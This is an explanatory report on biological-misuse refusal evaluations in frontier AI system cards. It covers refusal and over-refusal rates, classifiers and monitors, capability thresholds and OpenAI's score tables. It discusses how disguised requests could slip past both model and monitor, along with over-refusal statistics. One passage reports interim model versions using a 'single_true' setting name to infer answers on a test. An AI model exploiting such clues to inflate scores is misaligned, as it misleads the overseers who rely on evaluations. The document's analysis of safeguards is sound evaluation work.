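# Biological-misuse refusal evaluations in frontier AI system cards: categories, thresholds and reporting

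## What a biological refusal evaluation measures

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with an AI model to report how it tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all publish them, and the cards for their most capable models include reporting on biological weapons. One of the tests is a refusal evaluation, which checks whether a model declines harmful requests and answers legitimate ones.

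Biology has its own refusal tests because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) points out that a model able to reason over biological data or guide a laboratory experiment could speed up vaccine design, but could also help someone with little expertise recreate a known threat. A question about a virology experiment reads the same whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker typed it. Requests that serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm are called dual-use, and a plain choice between answering and refusing handles them badly. From GPT-5 onward, OpenAI has therefore trained its models to give what it calls safe completions, which explain a subject in general terms and leave out the detail needed to act on it. A test that only counted refusals would mark such an answer as a failure.

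The misuse that worries developers also takes time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Most refusal evaluations grade one response or one conversation at a time, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would withstand someone who keeps trying. Some cards add a defender success rate, the share of attacks a model withstands, to cover that case.

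### Capability tests and refusal tests

A refusal evaluation measures what help users can get from a model, whereas a capability test measures what the model could do for them without safeguards. Developers usually run capability tests on a helpful-only model, a test version without refusal training, because otherwise a refusal would look like a lack of knowledge.

The two can give opposite impressions of the same model. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested both versions of GPT-5's reasoning model on agent tasks, which take several steps and require software tools. The helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced humans, except in laboratory automation, while the version with safeguards refused every prompt. On SecureBio's question-and-answer benchmarks, however, the safeguarded version rarely refused. It scored 41.4% on a virology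 test where human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

The same questions can be used to measure either a model's hazardous knowledge or how often its safeguards block a request. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic took two outside question sets built to measure hazardous knowledge and ran them through the classifiers that guard the model. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one set, 72.3% of the other, and everything from an internal trial closer to the threats Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic had not expected to block all of the outside questions, since both sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, so a block rate of 65% on questions like these may not be a failure.

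### The layers a request passes through

Model-level refusal occurs when a model declines a biology question, or answers it only in general terms, because it was trained to do so. In a product like ChatGPT, the model is also surrounded by system-level safeguards, which are classifiers, monitors and account rules that can block, reroute or restrict a request regardless of how the model responds.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025, describes the basic arrangement. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, the monitor, which classifies the response's content and determines whether the user may see it. The system scans the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes additional classifiers that read the model's internal activations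 as it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content, the output pauses while a separate check runs.

Anthropic also puts classifiers on both input and output. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes combining them with offline monitoring, which can be slower and more accurate because it runs after the fact. With its later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

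OpenAI backs up these automatic checks with enforcement against accounts. It may watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suspend it or ban it, and in extreme cases may notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on ChatGPT agent by running two days of traffic from its red teamers, the testers it hires to break safeguards, through the enforcement system. The system queued every tester active in those two days for human review, and OpenAI staff banned them all. The result is encouraging, but everyone in the sample was trying to misuse the product, so the test doesn't show how often the system would flag an innocent researcher.

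Vetted access relaxes some restrictions for approved users. OpenAI gives approved life-science organisations more detailed help with dual-use work, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests from all users. Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifier blocks after checking their identity, security practices and past compliance with its usage policy.

A published score may cover one of these layers or all of them together. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model, without its monitors, on difficult prompts written by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 0.921 of the responses stayed within policy. OpenAI says its other safeguards were needed for the remaining 0.079. The 0.921 score therefore understates the protection of the whole product, while a whole-product score would overstate how well the model behaves on its own.

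Anthropic said at launch that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 goes to selected partners with safeguards lifted in some areas. A refusal score for that model would mean very little unless it came with the configuration tested. The configuration can also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a benchmark of 542 expert-written prompts, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts after Google added API-level blocks. The change took place within three months, and the model's name stayed the same.

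### Two errors and the measures built on them

A safeguard can fail by letting unsafe help through or by turning away a legitimate request. The second error is over-refusal. Four measures describe how often each one happens:

- The safe completion rate is the share of test responses that stay within the developer's safety policy, whether by refusing or by answering safely. OpenAI's 2025 cards label it "not_unsafe".
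- The violation rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers against policy.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines. Some cards print the reverse, the share it does not decline.
- Monitor recall is the share of unsafe responses that the monitor catches.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, 200 dual-use and 700 benign. The model violates policy by answering 6 of the harmful requests and by giving forbidden detail in response to 14 of the dual-use ones. It declines 21 of the benign requests. A monitor then checks every response. It blocks 5 of the 6 harmful answers and 12 of the 14 unsafe dual-use answers, but it also mistakenly blocks 14 of the 679 good answers to benign requests.

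| Measure | Model alone | Model with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, harmful requests | 6% (6 of 100) | 1% (1 of 100) |
| Safe completion rate, harmful requests | 94% | 99% |
| Safe completion rate, dual-use requests | 93% (186 of 200) | 99% (198 of 200) |
| Over-refusal rate, benign requests | 3% (21 of 700) | 5% (35 of 700) |
| Monitor recall | does not apply | 85% (17 of 20) |

On harmful requests, the violation rate and the safe completion rate add up to 100% only when both use the same prompts and the same grader. In that case, each can be calculated from the other.

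Pooling the three groups raises the safe completion rate. Over all 1,000 requests, the model alone has a rate of 98%, because every response to a benign question counts as safe, including the 21 pointless refusals. Without the benign requests, the rate is 93%. A model that refused everything would have a safe completion rate of 100% either way, but also an over-refusal rate of 100%, so the safe completion rate and the over-refusal rate don't mean much without each other.

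The score in the dual-use row would be the same whether its 186 safe responses were all useful general explanations or all flat refusals, although a working virologist would certainly notice the difference.

Prompt difficulty matters at least as much as the formula. OpenAI builds its general safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Benign prompts vary in difficulty too. When SecureBio examined the harmless questions that the more cautious models had refused, it found that most were closely related to a dangerous topic. A benign set of schoolbook biology questions would probably have missed these refusals.

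Over-refusal can also be a deliberate choice. Anthropic wrote that it set Fable 5's classifiers to fire on some requests it knew were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety. OpenAI similarly says that it favoured recall in its monitor and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses. On a set of challenging examples, the monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) of 0.647.

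Those figures cover only the second stage. The fast classifier in front of the monitor had a recall of 0.960, and the monitor doesn't check what the classifier misses, so the two together must catch less than the monitor would alone. Multiplying their recalls gives about 0.80, but this is a rough estimate because OpenAI measured the stages on different material and their mistakes may overlap.

Precision is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how rare unsafe responses are. In the invented test, 17 of the monitor's 31 blocks were correct, so its precision was 55%. If the same monitor read 20 unsafe responses among 100,000 good ones and erred at the same rate, it would still catch 17, and recall would stay at 85%. But it would also block about 2,060 good responses, and fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct. Real traffic contains more easy questions than a test set does, so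 the true rate of mistaken blocks is likely to be lower. Even so, precision measured on a test with a high share of harmful material gives researchers very little idea of how often the system will interrupt them.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on system cards use the word "threshold" for three separate things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's High tier similarly concerns help to novices. Better refusals do not move a model below a threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do when it does not refuse.

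No single test is enough to show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers therefore rely on indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular capability tests that count as evidence but not proof. OpenAI set its indicative threshold for a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures at 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert among 12 scientists with doctorates.

A policy boundary is the line between the requests a developer lets its model answer and those it wants refused. To train its classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses into those it prohibits, those it clearly permits, and a middle group that might be acceptable but is relevant to the threats it worries about. One model can have several boundaries. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations, while vetted researchers get a looser one. Every safe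 completion rate is measured against a boundary, so if a developer tightens its policy, an answer that used to pass can become a violation even though the model has not changed.

The pass mark is the minimum safeguard score that a developer requires before release. In 2025 Anthropic declined to set one for its safeguards as a whole, arguing that a precise target was hard to justify because nobody could yet ground the risk in real statistics. It instead set a qualitative requirement that safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI suggested that a numerical mark would have to be very demanding, saying in remarks quoted by Futurism that neither 99 percent nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. The refusal scores that OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 fall well short of that, so they could be acceptable only if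 refusal is one of several layers of protection. OpenAI did set a numerical minimum for one component, tuning the fast classifier for ChatGPT agent to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, but this is a design target for a topic filter rather than a condition for releasing the product.

Before 2025, developers already trained models to refuse dangerous biological requests, but they rarely reported a separate score for those refusals in their system cards. Biology appeared mostly under capability testing. Refusal results covered broad categories such as hate or illicit advice, on tests that OpenAI's recent models passed almost perfectly. Up to May 2025, Anthropic had released every model under baseline protections that included refusal training. It then launched Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers against biological weapons, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first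 High-capability model in biology. Neither company had established that its model crossed the threshold, and both called the step a precaution. Reporting changed because each company now had to argue in public that its safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic published a separate safeguards report with block rates and red-teaming results. OpenAI scored ChatGPT agent's model and monitors separately. On the red teamers' prompts, the model alone scored 0.879, compared with 0.779 for the earlier o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated High.

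## How OpenAI rates biological capability and sorts requests

OpenAI assigns capability tiers under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules first published in December 2023. Biology and chemistry form one category, while cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are rated separately. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI relies mainly on biological tests to rate the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

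Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff argue in an internal report that the safeguards meet this standard, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. OpenAI publishes only a summary because the full report contains details that could help an attacker. It also guards the helpful-only version of the model against theft, because anyone who stole it would get no refusals.

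At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards for its own use of the model during development. OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in biology, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model's saved copies, monitoring every internal run in which the model used tools, and pausing work that did not comply with the new controls. A Critical rating in biology would presumably require some different measures, and OpenAI is still considering which.

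### How the High rating spread

OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past it.

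Three weeks later OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model High, again as a precaution. It did not give that rating to the faster GPT-5 model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of OpenAI's Instant models, built for quick everyday chat, to receive a High rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the High biological rating to a whole family of models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of Sol and Luna, again treating both as High, so even free ChatGPT users now get a High-rated model by default. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), November's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same biological rating.

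The High tier is now very broad. It includes both Luna and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so comparing models within the tier requires their test scores.

### The threat model

OpenAI decides what to block by working out how an attack might proceed. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts mapped the phases through which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They listed dozens of techniques an attacker could try, then looked for the critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI would play a central part in completing it.

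This work identified two main routes to harm. In the first, a model helps novices obtain or create a known threat and deploy it, which is the High threshold. In the second, a model gives experts that kind of help. Strictly speaking, neither threshold covers the second route, since High concerns novices and Critical concerns new threats. OpenAI added safeguards against it anyway because its advisers had raised it as a concern.

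The mapping also indicated that an attacker would need to question a model for weeks or months, and Anthropic makes the same assumption. OpenAI still expects an attacker to need repeated help from GPT-6 Astra, so it is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of defence.

The assumption weakens as each answer becomes more useful. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent, and found that it could complete complex, multi-part requests in one interaction more effectively than earlier models. If that trend continues, an attacker will need fewer exchanges, and the safeguards will have fewer chances to detect the misuse.

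OpenAI has since expanded the threat model. It now uses three detailed scenarios for the High capability level, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and has shown them only to selected outside reviewers. It is preparing four more for the Critical level. A two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped it choose five bottlenecks to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

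### From the threat model to a policy boundary

OpenAI turned the threat model into a taxonomy of biological content, which it published with ChatGPT agent and reused for GPT-5. OpenAI uses the taxonomy to train the model, run the monitor and choose accounts for human review. The taxonomy has three main categories.

| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons processes and unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refused | Blocked |
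| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, propagation, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating agent | General explanation only | Detailed help possible |
| Low-risk dual use | Scientific explanations and overviews that would not directly equip someone to do the work | Answered | Answered |

Legitimate researchers lose the most help in the middle row. OpenAI's definition includes work on vaccines and medicines, so a virologist with an ordinary account may get an overview when they need a protocol. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's examples of restricted help include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. Toxins do not replicate, so the restricted area is now wider than the 2025 definition of high-risk dual use.

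OpenAI also offers vetted organisations a specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. It made the model available worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI still tests the model's capabilities, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same four Critical tests as the GPT-6 Astra card.

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's refusal scores under the labels "severe", "dual use" and "benign", which replace the 2025 categories. The score table doesn't define these labels, but OpenAI measures safety on the first two and over-refusal on the third. "Severe" therefore seems to correspond to weaponization, and "benign" to questions the model should answer.

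The match is only approximate, because the monitor uses the taxonomy to classify responses, while the newer labels describe prompts. For example, a dual-use question about growing a virus has the same label however the model answers it. A response that explains the principle is low-risk dual use and passes, while one that supplies a working procedure is high-risk dual use and fails.

### The tests for High

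OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices. They lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and they struggle to work out why an experiment has failed. OpenAI ran four written tests of these abilities on GPT-6 Astra, as well as four tests on biological design for the Critical threshold.

| Test | Tier | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold reached? |
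|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.78% (63.11% adjusted) | Yes |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 54% | 41.36% (45.37% adjusted) | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 80% | 63.33% (90.00% adjusted) | Only when adjusted |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46% adjusted) | Yes |
| AAV packaging | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | No |
| SHP2 protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
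| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | No |

The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the error in a published procedure. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that are not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes. A model therefore can't do well just by remembering the literature.

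The adjusted figures count every refusal as a correct answer, and OpenAI treats them as an upper bound on ability. On the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions, the adjustment determines whether the model reaches the 80% line. The raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers and the adjusted score to 54, because the model refused or did not fully answer 16 questions. It would need to get ten of those right to reach 80%, and guessing among the four choices would give it about four. It got 86% of the other questions right, so ten seems plausible unless the 16 were harder.

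Under this method, a model's adjusted score rises as it refuses more questions, so better safety training can look like greater biological ability. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in score to the model's safety training.

The thresholds come mostly from the scores of human experts who took the same tests. OpenAI usually uses the 80th percentile, the score that only a fifth of the experts beat. The virology threshold is an estimate from SecureBio's results for 36 virologists. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA, and 12 took TroubleshootingBench. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one or two different recruits could have moved the threshold by several points.

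For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI instead uses a consensus baseline of 80%, the score from taking the most common expert answer to each question. In 2025 OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert on this test at 63%, and GPT-6 Astra's raw score would have reached that lower baseline without adjustment. OpenAI also labels the 54% figure for ProtocolQA inconsistently, as the consensus baseline in the ChatGPT agent card and as the 80th-percentile score in the GPT-6 Astra card.

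### The tests for Critical

To assess whether a model has reached the Critical level, OpenAI tests whether it can predict the results of real experiments that are harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work. OpenAI ran the three newest tests on both the standard and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra, and the table above shows the better result.

The AAV test comes from Dyno Therapeutics. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is used to carry gene therapies, and the model must predict how well variants of its outer shell will assemble. The model is given 5,000 measured examples and predicts 1,100 more. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. GPT-6 Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold, the same point its predecessor, GPT-5.6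 Sol, had already reached with a score of 0.529.

SHP2 is a well-studied human protein. OpenAI gives the model the effects of about half of a set of mutations on the protein's function, and the model predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions with R², the share of the variation they account for. The cell-entry test covers how readily three bat coronaviruses can use the receptors of 35 mammals. The academics who ran the experiment used stand-in viruses that could not reproduce, and introduced no new mutations.

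In the fourth test, the model follows a bacteria-infecting virus over 30 days and predicts which mutations will appear next. The score penalises low probabilities for mutations that did appear. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's score of 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40 means that it gave the real mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the threshold.

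Refusals do not seem to explain the low scores. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the standard model on cell entry and mutation prediction, but worse on SHP2, where it scored 0.35.

OpenAI set these thresholds largely by judgement. For the three new tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts. For mutation prediction, it also calculated a baseline from sites where mutations recurred. It took internal and outside advice on the AAV threshold. The experts could give informed opinions about which scores would be worrying, but nobody has yet seen what a model that scores 0.60 on SHP2 can do with a pathogen. OpenAI gives a single figure for each test, so readers can't tell how far the 14 experts agreed. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

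OpenAI has already retired two earlier Critical tests, whose thresholds drew on a survey of 20 experts. In the first, the model had to find the one protein among five candidates that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. The threshold was 30%. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one would bind from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A model with that clue could score about 20% by picking at random, which is close to the threshold. The released GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%.

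In the second retired test, GPT-6 Astra had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins. Computer models that predict binding compared its designs with those from Ledidi, a free tool. GPT-6 Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, against a threshold of 90%. A high score might have meant only that it had learned to reproduce the errors in those models' predictions. The three new tests use unpublished laboratory results instead.

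A laboratory study published after GPT-6 Astra's release suggests some caution in interpreting low scores on tests like these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across five targets for proteins designed by GPT-6 models. The 0.0% score came from a different task, picking one of five near-identical candidates, so the results don't conflict, but the score did not mean that these models were useless at protein design.

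### What GPT-6.2 adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that decide the High and Critical ratings from "additional informational assessments". The thresholds and scores in the table above apply to GPT-6 Astra, not its successor. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability rather than a distinct increase.

Some of GPT-6.2's newer tests cover bottlenecks that the four Critical tests leave out. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that the scientists have not shared publicly. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent computational methods, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

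The third, by Sequitur Research, relates directly to the part of the Critical definition about working without people. In a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Nobody guided it once a run had begun. OpenAI can use the test to track progress towards autonomous laboratory work, but does not yet have an indicative threshold for concern.

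### Is the High rating justified?

A sceptic could object that none of these scores, even if accurate, shows a novice making anything. The case for High is also weaker than three passes out of four suggests. The tacit-knowledge pass depends on the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI believes that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring both. The only pass without a qualification is on a virology test where the model chooses from a list of statements.

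The evidence was even weaker in 2025. ChatGPT agent's helpful-only version scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each use that version for three to five hours. They were impressed, but thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. In their view, beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

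OpenAI argues that its tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities the tests missed. It also argues that capability can accumulate gradually, so waiting for one decisive jump could mean missing the threshold altogether. Wet-lab uplift studies, which test whether a model helps people do real laboratory work better, could provide more direct evidence. OpenAI says that further studies of this kind may change the rating. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it was still describing the High rating as a precaution.

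This reply is a persuasive reason for adding safeguards. If OpenAI rates a model too high, some researchers lose detailed help, part of which vetted access can restore, whereas rating it too low could lead to severe and irreversible harm. Because the second mistake could be so much worse, fairly weak evidence is enough to justify safeguards. That evidence is not enough to show that the model can help a novice build a weapon, so a High rating is not proof that it can.

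Testing can confirm what a developer first assumed as a precaution, as it did for OpenAI in cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it had seen that model break into a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance, and it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. No biological test is both as direct and as safe to run.

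The precautionary argument is harder to reconcile with how OpenAI treats the Critical level. There too, the tests set only a lower bound on capability, and the thresholds are preliminary. Yet OpenAI treats scores below those thresholds on four tests as sufficient reason to keep GPT-6 Astra at High, although all four cover only design and not the other bottlenecks in OpenAI's threat model. The model did score well below the thresholds on three of the tests, which supports the decision, as does some expert probing. In 2025, specialists from Signature Science tried to get ChatGPT agent's model, without safeguards, to help design new threats, and rated none of the attempts Critical.

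For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to look for new threat ideas using a version without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into novel threats (quoted in Turner). But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge would. The Critical tier concerns what the model could do for an expert, who would ask much better questions.

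## OpenAI's biology refusal scores from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI rates a model High, it must show that its safeguards work, and the first safeguard is the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports refusal scores in a table called the Biology Model Refusal Evaluation. The prompts come from red-teaming, production (conversations with real users), and synthetic examples that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI tests the model without its monitors, so the scores measure only the model's own refusals.

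For severe and dual-use prompts, OpenAI reports the safe completion rate, labelled "safe". For benign prompts, it reports how often the model does not over-refuse. OpenAI described the benign prompts as low-risk work involving advanced biology when it discussed the GPT-5.6 results.

The table below gives each score with its error rate in brackets. The rows for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra come from the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026. The rest come from the GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published on September 3 and extended on September 22.

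| Model | Severe: safe | Dual use: safe | Benign: not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.900 (10.0%) | 0.921 (7.9%) | 0.848 (15.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.961 (3.9%) | 0.955 (4.5%) | 0.696 (30.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 (4.2%) | 0.926 (7.4%) | 0.917 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 (5.7%) | 0.911 (8.9%) | 0.989 (1.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.950 (5.0%) | 0.911 (8.9%) | 0.978 (2.2%) |
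| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.946 (5.4%) | 0.926 (7.4%) | 0.989 (1.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 (0.2%) | 0.970 (3.0%) | 0.978 (2.2%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 (0.2%) | 0.980 (2.0%) | 0.964 (3.6%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 (1.5%) | 0.962 (3.8%) | 0.958 (4.2%) |

### From scores to error rates

Scores this close to 1 are easier to compare as error rates. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the severe score rose by only 0.055, but the rate of unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. Because OpenAI rounds scores to three decimal places, Sol's rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 38 times Astra's. Unsafe responses to dual-use prompts fell from 8.9% to 3.0%, while over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

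Sol had changed in the opposite direction. Its rates of unsafe responses to severe and dual-use prompts were each 1.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, while its over-refusal rate was 1.1%, down from 8.3%. OpenAI called this a slight regression in safety and a meaningful reduction in over-refusal. It may have wanted the change because earlier models refused so many benign prompts. GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of them, twice GPT-5.2's rate, and a biologist would have found it very hard to work with.

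Changes in OpenAI's level of caution don't fully explain these swings. Changing only how cautious a model is would reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other, but GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in all three columns, so it must be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models, did worse than GPT-6 Sol in all three, which suggests that it is worse at making that distinction. Astra and Sol seem to differ mainly in caution, since Sol is slightly safer on dual-use prompts and declines more of the benign ones.

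In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI claims that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI bases this claim on its general safety tests. In biology, over-refusal increased, as OpenAI acknowledges beside the table.

Error rates alone don't show whether Astra's trade was a good one, because that also depends on how often each kind of request occurs. With equal numbers of severe and benign prompts, Astra avoids five unsafe responses for every extra refusal, but severe requests are much rarer in real traffic. If one biology request in 10,000 were severe (an invented figure), Astra would make about 2,000 extra refusals for each unsafe response avoided. The real number is probably lower, since most biology questions are easier than OpenAI's benign prompts. Even thousands of extra refusals might be worth accepting to avoid one unsafe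 response, given how much worse an unsafe response could be.

### How much the monitors catch

Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of severe prompts, and OpenAI's monitors are meant to stop such responses. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's whole monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% on a set of challenging biology examples. If the monitoring system's errors were independent of the model's, it would miss about 3 of the 57 unsafe responses Sol gives per 1,000 severe prompts.

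That assumption is optimistic, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor. OpenAI tries to limit the overlap by training the model separately from the classifiers. The monitor's recall was 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on the model's responses. Two independent checks with those rates would together miss about 1.3% of cases, but the monitor's overall recall implies that it missed 5.2%. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks must often have missed the same cases. Two parts of one monitor presumably share more weaknesses than a monitor and a separately trained model do, so 3 in 1,000 could still be roughly right, though it is better treated as an optimistic estimate.

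OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that the model itself would give. The monitor could therefore also block a researcher's harmless question that resembles a restricted request, even if the model would answer it. The 2.2% over-refusal rate in the benign column would not include such blocks.

### A stricter boundary and a looser one

All of these scores are for the ordinary policy boundary. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter boundary that covers a wider range of dual-use requests. OpenAI can switch this boundary on for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and reports a safe completion rate of 0.977 under it.

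This score measures something different from Astra's ordinary dual-use score of 0.970, so the slightly higher number does not by itself show a small improvement. If 97 of 100 dual-use responses were acceptable under the ordinary policy and the stricter policy forbade 20 of those, a model that gave the same responses would score 0.77 under the stricter policy. To reach 0.977 on such prompts, it would have to change its behaviour considerably under the stricter policy. However, OpenAI does not specify which prompts it used, and a set with few borderline requests would make the score much easier to reach.

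OpenAI also gives no over-refusal rate for the stricter setting. This omission is unfortunate because some flagged users will be legitimate researchers, who have the most to lose when a model becomes more cautious. OpenAI may prompt a flagged user to apply for vetted access. OpenAI describes the second biological boundary only for Astra. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the safeguards designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

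Vetted access loosens the refusal boundary. OpenAI's programme, now called Trusted Access for Biology Research, grew out of an earlier one called Life Science Special Access. OpenAI admits organisations after checking the institution and its intended use. The equivalent programme for cybersecurity also accepts individuals who verify their identity, but OpenAI describes the biology programme only in terms of organisations. A capable biologist without a qualifying employer therefore seems to be subject to the ordinary boundary.

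It is less clear which safeguards OpenAI loosens for vetted users. OpenAI describes a more permissive configuration of the extra restrictions that its monitor enforces, but relaxing the monitor would not help if the model itself had learned to decline the question. Astra gives fewer forbidden answers to dual-use prompts than Sol did, so some approved users may find it less useful for the work they applied to do, unless the model's own behaviour is also changed for them.

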